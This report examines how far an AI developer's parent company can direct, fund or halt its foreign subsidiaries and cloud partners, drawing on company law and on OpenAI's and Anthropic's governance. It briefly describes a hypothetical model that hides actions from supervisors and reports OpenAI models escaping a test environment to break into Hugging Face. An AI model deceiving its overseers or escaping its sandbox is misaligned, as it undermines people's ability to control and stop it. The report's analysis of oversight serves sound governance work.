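# Whether an AI developer's headquarters can direct, fund or halt its subsidiaries and cloud partners abroad

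## How an AI developer's group is built and what control over it means

A large AI developer is a group of companies. A parent company, usually in the developer's home country, owns the others, and "headquarters" means the parent's board and executives. Each subsidiary has its own directors, contracts and bank accounts, and is subject to the law of the country that registered it. Firms outside the group own most of the computers on which the developer trains its models (a long computation in which a model learns from data) and then runs them for customers. If headquarters decides that a model is too dangerous to continue, separate companies in several countries may have to act before its training or use stops.

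OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), a notice to business customers about the companies that handle their data, shows part of one such structure. OpenAI Global, LLC is the parent of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which is the parent of OpenAI, LLC, which is the parent of companies in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Japan. The notice also has a longer list of outside companies. Microsoft supplies cloud infrastructure in 23 countries, Oracle and Google in six each, CoreWeave in five, Cerebras in two and Amazon in one. The notice covers customer data only, so a company that only trained models or held a lease would not appear.

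### Why developers form companies abroad

The most obvious reason for an AI developer to open offices abroad is that it has customers there. In September 2025 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, said nearly 80% of Claude's consumer use was outside the United States, according to *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), a Reuters story in Business Standard. It planned more than 100 new posts in Dublin, London and Zurich and an office in Tokyo. It later announced plans for offices in Paris and Munich, and in CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich* the company said its European staff did everything from research and engineering to sales. An office need not be a separate company, though employment law and sales contracts tend to push developers towards forming one. The kind of work done abroad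 matters if headquarters orders a halt, because researchers can do much more with a model than a sales team can.

European data law has a similar effect. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary the data controller for users in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland, which makes it the company legally responsible for how it uses their personal data. Experts in ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* thought this was a significant step towards compliance but still had questions about American influence. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), business customers in the EEA and Switzerland also contract with OpenAI Ireland Ltd., while all others contract with OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

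Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, under Irish law, and an arbitrator in Dublin settles disputes. So the Irish company must give notice when Anthropic wants to end service to a European business, with 30 days' notice required to end a contract for convenience. It can suspend service faster on grounds that include an attack on the service, a customer's breach of the rules, illegality and a material rise in cost. None of these clearly covers a fear that the model itself has become dangerous, though "a risk to" the services might be read to include it.

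Tax is a less obvious reason. Many countries make a customer withhold part of a payment to a foreign seller, and the rate often depends on a treaty between the two countries, so it matters where the selling company is resident. (A customer that withholds tax on a payment to Anthropic must pay enough extra for Anthropic to receive the full price.) A developer that leases or builds data centres abroad also tends to want a local company to sign for the site, the permits and the electricity.

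### Why most of the computing belongs to others

The largest models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the best-known independent developers own few of them. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI computing, reports in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent capacity from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

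Anthropic relies on partners for data centres largely because it could hardly have paid to build them from its own revenue. It had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and has promised more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, much of it owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

The cloud suppliers also invest in AI developers and compete with them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff counted more than $20 billion of investment across the three partnerships and noted that each cloud company also develops its own AI models. They found that the investments gave the cloud companies shares in the developers and in their revenue, along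 with certain rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. More recently, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models, according to an Anthropic filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

A cloud company may not own the machines either. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller firms and rents it out to its own customers, as Epoch AI notes, so the person who can cut the power in a given building may work for a firm that has a contract with Microsoft but not with the developer. This could change, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in 2026.

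### Parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and partners

US securities law has a definition of control that fits this subject well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Definitions of terms* (2011) defines control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of another company, whether that power comes from voting shares, a contract or something else. Under this definition, a parent that has this power controls its subsidiary even if it never gives it an order.

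A parent is a company that controls another, directly or through a chain of companies. A subsidiary is a separate company that a parent controls, usually by owning most or all of its voting shares. In an example from the FTC's merger rules, A owns all of B and B owns 75% of C, so A controls both. If two companies each hold half the votes in a third, neither can outvote the other, and the FTC treats both as its ultimate parents.

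A national affiliate is a company in one country that the developer works with through a minority stake, a joint venture or a licence but does not fully control. (American securities lawyers use "affiliate" more strictly, for a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares its controller.) A cloud partner is an independent company that supplies the developer with computing, sells the developer's models, or does both. Safety decision-makers are the people or bodies entitled to delay or stop a model on safety grounds, such as a board, a trust, particular executives or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

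### Directing, funding and halting

To direct is to give an order that the recipient has a duty to obey. To fund is to send money, withhold it or get it back. Money moves within a group as share capital, loans, service fees and dividends (together, intra-group finance), and bringing it home from a foreign subsidiary is called repatriation. To halt a model can mean to stop training it, stop the developer's own staff using it, cancel its release, or end the service that customers already have. A developer can do any one of these without the others, so "halt" is only clear when the activity is specified.

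Different people often hold these powers. An engineer with the right password can halt a training run without the authority to do so, while the directors who have that authority lack the password. A finance chief may be able to cut off a foreign laboratory's funding without any say over its researchers' day-to-day work. An assessment of each power should therefore cover who has the legal right to use it, who has the practical means, and what losses using it would cause.

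Headquarters has four means of controlling its subsidiaries and cloud partners, which are share ownership, contracts, payment and technical access. Technical access means having the passwords, the keys and physical control of the machines. A company can easily have one of the four and lack another.

Owning shares in an AI developer does not always bring voting rights. Anthropic plans to sell stock to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes Class N shares that have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote. Their holders are mainly business partners, and the blogger thezvi names Google and Amazon in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The founders will have a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no economic rights. Four of the seven founders can decide an ordinary question, according to Mint's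 *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). However, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects the majority of the board.

An investor can gain influence over a company without controlling it. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13 billion as of March 2025, when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended about 14 months of scrutiny. The CMA did not believe that Microsoft had moved from material influence (a real say in a company's policy) to de facto control (the ability to settle that policy in practice).

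A company can fulfil a contract for an AI service only while the machines that run the service are available. Anthropic Ireland has the agreements with European customers, but it depends on another company to deliver the service. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend those customers' service if one of its own vendors cuts Anthropic off.

Ownership does not guarantee technical access either. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, belongs to the same group as Google's data centres. Epoch AI points out that the laboratory cannot use a large portion of their computing because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other purposes. Conversely, Oracle and CoreWeave run OpenAI's services on their hardware, although OpenAI lists them as third parties outside its group.

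### An invented developer

Suppose there is an American developer called Tarn. Its parent company, Tarn, Inc., has a safety committee made up of board members. The parent owns all of Tarn Ireland, which signs contracts with European customers and collects their payments. It also owns all of Tarn China, a research company in Shanghai that depends on money the parent sends each month and keeps a copy of Tarn's current model on its own small cluster of machines. An American cloud partner hosts the current model for Tarn, sells access to it to its own customers, and supplies the machines Tarn is using to train the next one. In a fourth country, a telecoms operator runs a licensed copy of the current model on its own machines. The operator has paid three years' fees in advance, and Tarn owns no part of it.

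Tarn sent the model weights, the file of learned numbers that make up the model, to Shanghai and to the operator. Anyone with a usable copy and the hardware can run the model.

One morning the committee reads test results suggesting that the current model hides some of its actions from its human supervisors, and that its half-trained successor does so more often. The committee wants to stop training the successor and stop all use of the current model, inside and outside the group, by that evening.

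| Place | What has to stop | Who must act | What headquarters has to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn, Inc. | Training of the next model | Tarn's engineers or, failing them, the cloud partner | Authority over staff; technical access |
| Tarn Ireland | Service to European customers | Engineers in the US; Irish directors for the contracts | All the shares; technical access |
| Tarn China | Internal use of the local copy | Managers and engineers in Shanghai | All the shares; the monthly transfer |
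| Cloud partner | Sales of the current model to its own customers | The cloud partner's staff | A contract; payments for computing |
| National operator | Service from the licensed copy | The operator's engineers | A licence |

The training run looks easiest to stop, since Tarn's engineers can do it remotely, although Tarn may still have to pay for the machines. The engineers can also cut off European customers without telling the Irish subsidiary, because the service runs on the cloud partner's machines in the United States. The subsidiary's directors would then have to answer for contracts broken by a decision they didn't make.

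The Shanghai subsidiary is harder to stop quickly than the ownership chart suggests. The parent owns every share and may be able to replace the directors, but someone there has to switch off the machines or delete the file, and withholding next month's transfer would not stop the subsidiary today. Tarn's control over the cloud partner depends largely on whether their contract lets Tarn withdraw a model at short notice. The operator is the hardest to stop. Tarn has no shares in it and no password to its machines, and the operator has already paid three years of fees, so Tarn can only bring a claim under the licence and perhaps ask the operator to stop.

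All five are more complicated if Tarn has to refund customers and keep paying for idle machines, because some of the cash it needs is in a Dublin account belonging to a company whose directors have their own duties.

### What the evidence can bear

Legal rules determine what a parent company may order and which directors must obey, but they are a poor guide to how quickly anyone will comply or whether a foreign court would help within a day.

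Contracts, policies and filings record what the companies promised or described on a particular date, and they quickly become outdated. The CMA noted that the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI kept changing during its investigation, and Anthropic warns on the cover of its filing that the information is incomplete and may change. Companies also write these documents with investors and litigants in mind. Outsiders often have to estimate financial figures that developers do not disclose, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its numbers involve some guesswork.

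Engineers' descriptions and sworn testimony address more directly whether a switch exists and who can reach it. But each covers one system at one time, and the witness often works for a party with something to lose.

Actual disputes, state orders and halts are the best evidence of what people do when they receive an order. Few such cases exist, several come from other industries, and their conditions may not recur. Managers who go along with a two-week pause might well resist an order to close permanently.

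## What company law lets a parent order a foreign subsidiary to do

A parent's legal power over a subsidiary comes from owning its shares. The law treats the subsidiary as a separate person with its own property, staff and debts, a principle called separate legal personality. Tarn, Inc. owns every share in Tarn China, but Tarn China owns the machines in Shanghai and employs the engineers who run them.

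The revised *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which took effect in July 2024, sets out an arrangement common to most countries. A company owns property separately from its shareholders and pays its debts from that property. Shareholders receive the returns, take part in important decisions and choose the managers, while the directors run the business under local law.

A company can also open a branch abroad, which is not a separate legal entity. Its staff work for the parent, so headquarters can give them orders as their employer, but the parent owes the branch's debts.

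The legal separation between a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary usually makes little difference, because the subsidiary's directors are often group executives who do what headquarters asks. It matters when a director refuses an order, or when a court has to decide who was responsible for one.

### Instructing the directors

Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, gives a parent a strong position. In *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court said that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. Panhandle, a gas pipeline group, was about to distribute the shares of its subsidiary Anadarko to its own shareholders. The day before the distribution, Anadarko's board voted 3–2 for contract changes that favoured Panhandle. All three directors in the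 majority held senior posts at Panhandle or its pipeline subsidiaries. Anadarko's general counsel had told the board that it owed a duty to the people about to receive the shares. The court found that it owed them no such duty, because Panhandle still owned all of Anadarko on the day of the vote.

The court later confined its ruling to what the directors owed those future shareholders, but the broader rule about wholly owned subsidiaries came from earlier Delaware cases. That rule helps a parent that wants to order an expensive halt, since a director who obeys does not breach a duty merely because the subsidiary loses money. It helps much less with a subsidiary registered in Dublin or Shanghai, because courts generally judge directors by the law of the country where the company is registered. Even in Delaware, directors have to consider other shareholders once the subsidiary has any.

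The directors of a British company manage it, but its shareholders can usually overrule them. Under the UK's model articles, the default rules for a company that has not written its own, shareholders can pass a special resolution directing the board to take or refrain from an action. This requires at least 75 per cent of the votes, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 5 Outline answers to problem questions*. A parent that owns all the shares can quickly sign such a resolution. The resolution cannot undo what the directors have already done, and the directors keep their own statutory duties.

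In Germany, a parent's power to instruct a subsidiary depends on the type of company. Most foreign groups use a GmbH, a private limited company. The GmbH law, as translated by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, requires managers to follow restrictions that shareholders impose by resolution. German lawyers interpret this as including a general right for shareholders to instruct managers. Managers who ignore such instructions may be personally liable, according to *Managing Directors in Germany* by the law firm Rose & Partner.

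However, the restriction applies only inside the company. If a manager signs a customer contract against instructions, the contract is still valid and the manager owes the company compensation, according to the Berlin chamber of commerce's *Rights and obligations of a managing director*. A GmbH manager who kept signing up users after headquarters ordered a halt could therefore leave the company with more contracts that it would have to break to carry out the order.

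An AG, the German form for large or listed companies, has a management board that runs the company on its own responsibility. Even a parent that owns all the shares has no general right to give that board orders. A separate supervisory board appoints the management board's members for up to five years and can dismiss them only for serious cause. A shareholders' vote of no confidence counts as serious cause unless the reasons for it are clearly irrelevant.

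The parent can change this with a domination agreement, a contract that puts the AG's management under its direction. It can then give orders that harm the AG but serve the group, and the AG's board may refuse an order only if it obviously does not serve the group. The agreement needs the approval of three quarters of the share capital represented at a shareholders' meeting and takes effect only once it is entered in the commercial register, so a parent cannot arrange one at short notice to halt the AG's work. Without an agreement, a parent may not make the AG act to its own disadvantage unless it compensates the AG.

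In India and China a parent usually relies on the articles of association (the company's internal rules) and on its power to choose the directors. The articles can require the parent's approval for certain decisions, which could include a halt to operations. In China a controlling shareholder that instructs directors to act against the company's interests shares their liability, and the 2024 law forbids shareholders from abusing their rights in ways that harm the company. A director of a Chinese subsidiary who is asked to close a profitable service might well object on both grounds.

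### Replacing a director who refuses

If a subsidiary's director refuses an order, the first step is a shareholder resolution. The company directly above the subsidiary has to pass it, and that may not be the company at the top. For example, the parent of OpenAI's Irish company is OpenAI, LLC, which has two more companies above it. A safety committee at the top has to get each company in the chain to act. That takes minutes if the same few people sign for all of them, but it could take much longer if one is a foreign holding company with cautious directors of its own.

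The time needed to remove a director depends largely on whether the director has a right to a hearing. Delaware shareholders can normally remove a director without giving a reason or holding a meeting. German shareholders can remove a GmbH manager at any time, unless the articles require an important reason, and a sole shareholder only has to record the decision in writing and sign it. Shareholders can generally appoint a replacement by email, according to DLA Piper's *Global Guide to Directors' Duties*. However, the articles may give these powers to another body, and in companies with large workforces the law itself gives them to a supervisory board that includes employee representatives, according to the German law firm SZA (2023).

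Removing a director takes longer in the UK. Section 168 of the *Companies Act 2006* lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority at a meeting, regardless of the director's contract. The director gets a copy of the notice, may send written objections to the shareholders and may speak at the meeting. According to LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?*, shareholders must give 28 days' notice and cannot use a written resolution instead of a meeting. Even a sole shareholder must therefore wait four weeks and hold a meeting.

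A parent can get round this. The Act preserves any other power to remove a director, so the parent can write into the articles a right to dismiss directors by letter with immediate effect, as groups commonly do. It can also appoint enough new directors to outvote the one who refuses. Both are easy if somebody checked the articles when the company was formed.

In India, shareholders can remove a director by simple majority after the director has had a reasonable opportunity to be heard, under section 169 of the *Companies Act, 2013*, as published by the Income Tax Department. Every Indian company also needs at least one director who stays in the country for at least 182 days of the financial year, according to the text published by ICAI, the Indian accountants' institute. The financial year usually ends on 31 March, so an executive who flies in after 1 October normally cannot reach 182 days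 before it closes. If the only resident director refuses an instruction, headquarters needs a replacement who already lives in India and will take the job, and perhaps the legal risk, at short notice.

Dismissed directors may also be entitled to compensation, which would make removing them more expensive but not prevent it. British and German law both preserve such claims, and LegalVision warns that removing someone from the board does not end their employment contract.

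A manager's removal generally takes effect inside the company once the resolution is valid, but outsiders rely on the public register. German law requires the company to apply to register every change of manager, and the new manager must give an assurance that nothing disqualifies them. Until the register is updated, the dismissed manager may still be able to bind the company in dealings with people who don't know of the dismissal. Similarly, in China, a company cannot rely on an unregistered change against someone who dealt with it in good faith.

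A shareholder resolution removing a director does not automatically change the bank mandate, which lists the people whose payment instructions the bank will follow. The bank will typically want the resolution, proof of registration and identity documents for the new signatories. If the old director tells the bank that the removal is invalid, a careful bank may well refuse instructions from either side until a court decides.

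Passwords, door cards and encryption keys matter most for switching off a model, but they come last in the legal sequence. The company owns them, or at least the systems they open, and a dismissed director has to give them up. But a resolution doesn't itself give the company access, so if the director refuses and nobody else has administrator access, the company has to ask a local court for an order.

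| Company | Can shareholders instruct the board? | How they remove a director | Likeliest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation, wholly owned | The board manages, but in the parent's interests | Written consent, normally without a reason | Getting each company in the chain to sign |
| UK private company | Yes, usually with 75% of the votes | Simple majority at a meeting | 28 days' notice, unless the articles offer a quicker way |
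| German GmbH | Yes, by majority | At any time, unless the articles require a reason | Articles or employee rules that give the power to another body |
| German AG | Only under a domination agreement | The supervisory board, for grave cause | The supervisory board's consent |
| Indian private company | Mainly through the articles | Simple majority after a hearing | Finding another resident director |
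| Chinese limited company, wholly owned | Mainly through the articles | Written decision of the shareholder | Seals, registration and the bank |

China has made the largest recent change to these rules. Its revision added or changed 228 articles in a law that now has 266, according to WilmerHale's *China Revises Company Law Effective July 1* (2024). The UK's section 168 had no outstanding changes as of March 2025, though new British directors have had to verify their identity with the companies registry since November 2025. Germany has added a third subsection to its rule on removing GmbH managers, which lets managers step down temporarily for reasons such as illness or parental leave. India's current residence test comes from the *Companies (Amendment) Act, 2017*. Delaware made transactions with controlling shareholders easier to defend in 2025, which matters only where a subsidiary has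 other shareholders.

### Legal representatives and seals in China

Every Chinese company has a legal representative, one person whose acts in the company's name bind it. The public register and the business licence list who this is. Under the revised law, the representative must be a director or manager who carries out the company's affairs, a wider group than before according to JD Supra. The company's articles can limit what the representative may do, but the company cannot enforce the limit against an outsider who acted in good faith. A subsidiary may therefore have to honour a contract that its representative signed against headquarters' orders.

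The revised law makes the legal representative easier to replace. A representative who resigns as director or manager also ceases to be legal representative, and the company must appoint a successor within 30 days. The new representative now signs the application to change the register. Registration offices had often asked for the outgoing representative's signature, so a dismissed manager could easily block the change.

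However, the new rule does not get the company's seals back. A Chinese company has an official seal registered with the police, and usually separate ones for finance and contracts. Stamping a document with the official seal is a normal way for the company to agree to it, and banks and government offices generally expect to see the stamp. In 2019 China's Supreme People's Court told judges to ask whether the person using a seal had authority, and to give less weight to the seal itself. That guidance should help a parent that sues over a contract it had forbidden, but a bank clerk is more likely to go by the stamp.

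A company can sue for the return of its seals, or try to have new ones made and the old ones declared void, though the person holding the old ones may contest this. Arm's joint venture in China had this problem when its board dismissed the chief executive, who kept the seal. The sensible precaution is to have someone other than the legal representative keep the seals, ideally under a rule that two people must approve each use.

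### When a director may refuse

Directors in every country can refuse an order to break the law. In China, a shareholder resolution that violates a statute is invalid, so directors don't have to follow it. An order that only tells a subsidiary to stop using a model will rarely be illegal. The orders that tend to accompany it are more likely to break the law, such as orders to delete records that a regulator has asked the company to keep, or to send users' conversations to American investigators when local data law restricts the transfer. If the parent sends the stop order separately, a nervous director has less reason to delay it.

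Employment law allows most short halts. An employer can usually tell its engineers to stop working on a model as long as it keeps paying them, but it usually cannot dismiss them all within the same week. Making a halt permanent can therefore require consultations that a pause does not. Irish law requires at least 30 days of consultation before collective redundancies. German employers must hear the works council, if there is one, before each dismissal. Chinese companies must seek their trade union's opinion before deciding on a restructuring or dissolution.

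Insolvency creates the hardest conflict, because halting a subsidiary's work can make it insolvent. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court considered a €135 million dividend that a company had paid to its parent in 2009. The company was solvent at the time but might later have to pay to clean up a polluted river, and it entered insolvent administration almost ten years later. The judges agreed that directors must at some point consider creditors' interests as well as shareholders', but held that a real risk of eventual insolvency does not trigger this duty. Most of the judges said it begins when directors know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or close to it, or that insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. From then on, creditors' interests weigh more as the company's position worsens, and shareholders cannot excuse directors for neglecting them.

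The directors in *Sequana* were far from that point, but a subsidiary that has just stopped its only product could be there. It has lost its revenue but still owes rent, and its customers want refunds. If the parent then orders it to hand over its remaining cash, the directors may have to refuse. The German rule is more direct. GmbH managers who pay out assets needed to maintain the company's share capital remain liable even if they followed a shareholder resolution, where the money is needed to pay creditors. Directors may therefore want a written promise from the parent to cover the subsidiary's debts, and a parent that expects to order halts would do well to prepare one in advance.

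A duty to creditors does not require the subsidiary's directors to keep a dangerous model running, because continued service might lead to lawsuits that cost far more than refunding customers. But the directors would have to reach that view themselves and record their reasons, which they can hardly do if headquarters will not show them the test results.

### Joint ventures and minority stakes

Almost everything above assumes the parent holds a majority of the votes, and usually all of them. A developer with 30 per cent of a national affiliate cannot remove its directors. In the UK it could block a special resolution, because the other shareholders would have only 70 per cent, but it could not pass one. In an equally split joint venture, either side can block a decision, but neither can impose one.

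Any further power over the affiliate has to come from the shareholders' agreement or the articles. Such agreements often list reserved matters, which are decisions the company may not take without a particular shareholder's consent, such as approving the budget or appointing a chief executive. The shareholder can use this veto only to stop new decisions. If the affiliate already runs the developer's model under an approved business plan, there may be nothing left to veto. To halt the service, the developer needs either an express right to order a suspension or a licence it can withdraw.

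A local founder who holds shares and also sits on the board can be especially hard to remove. LegalVision's guide says that no article can exclude the right to remove a British director, but Company Law Club's *Director's removal from office* warns that articles can give a director's own shares enough extra votes to defeat the resolution. In China, removal may also be delayed, because a shareholder can ask a court within 60 days to cancel a resolution that broke the procedural rules.

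Reserved matters are also hard to enforce. If the affiliate's majority shareholders ignore one, the developer usually has to bring a claim against the other shareholders in court or arbitration. It may win damages months later, but that does little for a safety committee that wanted the model shut down the same day.

### Does controlling safety make the parent liable?

Separate legal personality normally protects a parent from its subsidiary's debts. Arguably, a parent endangers this protection if it takes charge of the subsidiary's safety, because injured people can then sue the parent for its own conduct. A cautious legal department might therefore advise headquarters to publish general principles and leave the decisions to local managers.

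The American authority is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which concerned pollution at a subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan. The US Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable merely because it owns and controls a subsidiary. It can be liable as an operator of the plant if it manages or directs work related to pollution, including decisions about complying with environmental rules. The court accepted that a parent may monitor performance, supervise budgets and set general policies without becoming an operator. But it sent the case back for the lower courts to examine the role of a manager who was employed only by the parent and had played a conspicuous part in the plant's environmental affairs. A head of safety at an AI developer who gives orders directly to engineers in a foreign subsidiary seems to be in a similar position.

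English law has moved in a similar direction through ordinary negligence. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), more than 1,800 Zambian villagers sued the London parent of a copper mining company over polluted water. The UK Supreme Court let the case proceed, partly because Vedanta had publicly claimed responsibility for environmental standards across the group and described how it monitored and enforced them. The court asked how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the relevant activity. In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), a claim by more than 40,000 Nigerians over oil spills, the court applied the same approach and rejected the idea that group-wide policies can never create a duty of care. Both rulings decided whether the claims could go ahead in England, and neither found the parent liable.

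A parent does risk liability for harm its subsidiary causes, and the risk probably grows as the parent controls safety in more detail. But this is a weak reason for an AI developer to control less. The judges in *Vedanta* said that a parent may owe a duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries and then fails to do so. The main developers have published safety policies that promise to test their models and hold them back in some circumstances. A developer that left its promise in place but gave up the means of fulfilling it might owe a duty it could not meet.

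An AI developer also differs from a mining group in what the parent does. Vedanta's subsidiary ran the mine, while the parent company Tarn, Inc. trained the model, tested it and sent the weights to Shanghai. People harmed by the model could sue Tarn, Inc. over those acts even if it had never given Tarn China an instruction. Those acts are also more obvious grounds for a claim than involvement in the subsidiary's affairs.

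Finally, a parent that owes a duty of care is liable only if its carelessness causes harm, and good control makes both less likely. A parent has a better reason to keep its distance when a national affiliate has built its own service on a licensed model and headquarters knows little about how people use it. If the parent starts approving the details of that service, it may become responsible for risks it is badly placed to judge. It could reasonably keep a narrow right to suspend the model and leave daily operation to the affiliate.

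In China, a sole shareholder is jointly liable for its company's debts unless it can prove that the company's property is separate from its own. Careless bookkeeping between Tarn and Tarn China would therefore put the parent at greater risk of liability than a well-recorded order to switch off a model.

### Tarn's Irish and Chinese companies

Tarn's engineers in the United States can cut off European customers themselves, so the parent needs the Irish directors mainly to handle the notices, refunds and talks with regulators that follow. Irish company law resembles British law. As sole shareholder, Tarn, Inc. can pass a special resolution directing the board to send the notices that day. If a director refuses, the standard removal procedure takes 28 days, unless the company's constitution provides a quicker one, but the parent can usually appoint two more directors and outvote the first. An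 Irish company without a director who lives in the European Economic Area must usually buy a bond, so Tarn should check whether it would need one before dismissing its only local director.

The Irish directors have better grounds to object to an order about money. Suppose Tarn Ireland holds €40 million and owes €55 million in refunds. Irish directors must consider creditors' interests when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is, or is likely to be, unable to pay its debts. They would probably be right to stop the service and refuse to send the €40 million to the parent.

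Tarn China is different because someone in Shanghai has to act. Suppose its only director, who is also its general manager and legal representative, thinks the committee has misread the tests. Tarn, Inc. can sign a written decision that removes her as director immediately and names a successor as director and legal representative. The successor can dismiss her as manager, sign the application to change the register and order the engineers to shut the machines down. If the committee meets at 9 a.m. in California, when it is midnight or 1 a.m. in Shanghai, all of this can on paper be done before morning there.

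The engineers then arrive at work and find an email from America telling them to obey someone they may never have met. Their old manager is still in the building. She has the seal and the administrator password, her name is still on the business licence, and she tells them the email is invalid. Some might comply anyway, particularly if they have read the test results and share the committee's worry. If they don't, the model keeps running, even though Tarn has a good case in a Chinese court.

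## What the developers' governance documents let safety bodies decide

Tarn's safety committee consists of the parent's own directors, so readers of the story could assume that the parent would carry out the committee's decision. A real developer has to put this in writing, because company law gives a parent's powers over its subsidiaries to the parent's board and shareholders. A safety committee or trust has only the powers that a charter, contract or board resolution grants it.

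Some of these documents let a safety body choose and remove directors. Others let it issue operating orders, such as an order not to release a model. A body that can only choose directors has to persuade or replace them before anyone is told to stop. Issuing an order directly is faster, but works only for the companies and activities the document covers. OpenAI's nonprofit has both powers, while Anthropic's trust works almost entirely through the board.

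### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must pursue both a stated public benefit and shareholder returns. OpenAI wanted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, contains the promises OpenAI made to get California's agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists eight commitments, including that the nonprofit controls the PBC and can halt releases through a safety committee.

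OpenAI's nonprofit holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), and it can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an assessment by critics of the deal, two thirds of the PBC's shareholders can remove directors too, but shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could therefore remove a director who kept voting for halts, but they could not choose the replacement.

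Paragraph 8 of the California memorandum requires the PBC's directors and the members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and they may not consider shareholders' financial interests. A director who votes to hold back a profitable model on safety grounds can cite this rule if an investor complains about the lost revenue.

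The rule still lets directors consider money when it affects the mission. A director could argue in good faith that a long halt would let a less careful competitor take the lead, or use up the cash that pays for safety research. The rule also does not extend to the directors of OpenAI's foreign subsidiaries. The directors of OpenAI Ireland, for example, still have their ordinary duties under Irish law.

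### Which companies the committee can reach

Under paragraph 9, the committee oversees the safety and security practices "of the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" in developing and deploying models. The phrase comes from an unpublished resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. "The Corporation" presumably means the nonprofit, which would make the PBC a controlled affiliate even though the nonprofit held only about 26% of the PBC's equity after the restructuring.

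The memorandum does not define "controlled affiliates". Under the securities-law definition of control, the phrase should cover the PBC and every company it controls, including the Irish, British and Japanese subsidiaries. It should exclude Microsoft, Oracle and the other cloud partners, as well as any company that only licenses a model or in which OpenAI has a small stake. It may or may not cover an equally split joint venture.

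However, the committee's right to oversee the affiliates does not include a right to give them orders. Paragraph 9 also promises a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This right does not cover the affiliates' actions. If researchers at a subsidiary in Dublin started a dangerous experiment on their own initiative, the committee could review it. To stop it, the committee would probably have to make the PBC use its power as a shareholder, and the order would then pass down the chain of companies. An email would be enough in most cases, but if a director of the subsidiary refused to comply, the committee would have no direct claim against them.

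The approval right is most useful before a model leaves the group. If Tarn's committee had the same powers as OpenAI's, it could have refused to let the parent send the weights to the telecoms operator, because the transfer is the parent's own act. Once the operator had the weights, the committee could only tell the parent to enforce the licence.

### Release, training and internal use

Paragraph 11 contains the committee's clearest power to give an operating order. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk through "mitigation measures". These go "up to and including" stopping a model's release, and the committee can demand them even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the model out. The text gives weaker support for stopping other activities.

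| What the committee wants to stop | Relevant wording | Does the committee have the power? |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | "halting the release" | Yes |
| A training run | "model development"; "mitigation measures" | Probably |
| Use by OpenAI's own staff | "deployment", if this includes internal use | Unclear |
| A service that customers already have | "deployment"; "mitigation measures" | Probably |

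The committee's power seems to cover stopping training as well as releases. "Up to and including" could mean that stopping a release is the most the committee can demand, but it could also introduce stopping a release as just one example of a severe measure. On that wider reading, the reference to "model development" in paragraph 9 brings in training. It would be odd for a committee that oversees the development of models to lack the power to stop a training run it thinks is dangerous. The Delaware announcement also calls the committee "a critical decision maker on safety and security issues", which is hard to reconcile with a power over launches alone. But an executive could reasonably ask where the contract allows an order to stop training. OpenAI had to give the contract to the California Attorney General but has not published it.

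Internal use matters because a model can do serious damage before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Nobody was proposing to release a model at that point, so a power over releases alone would not have helped.

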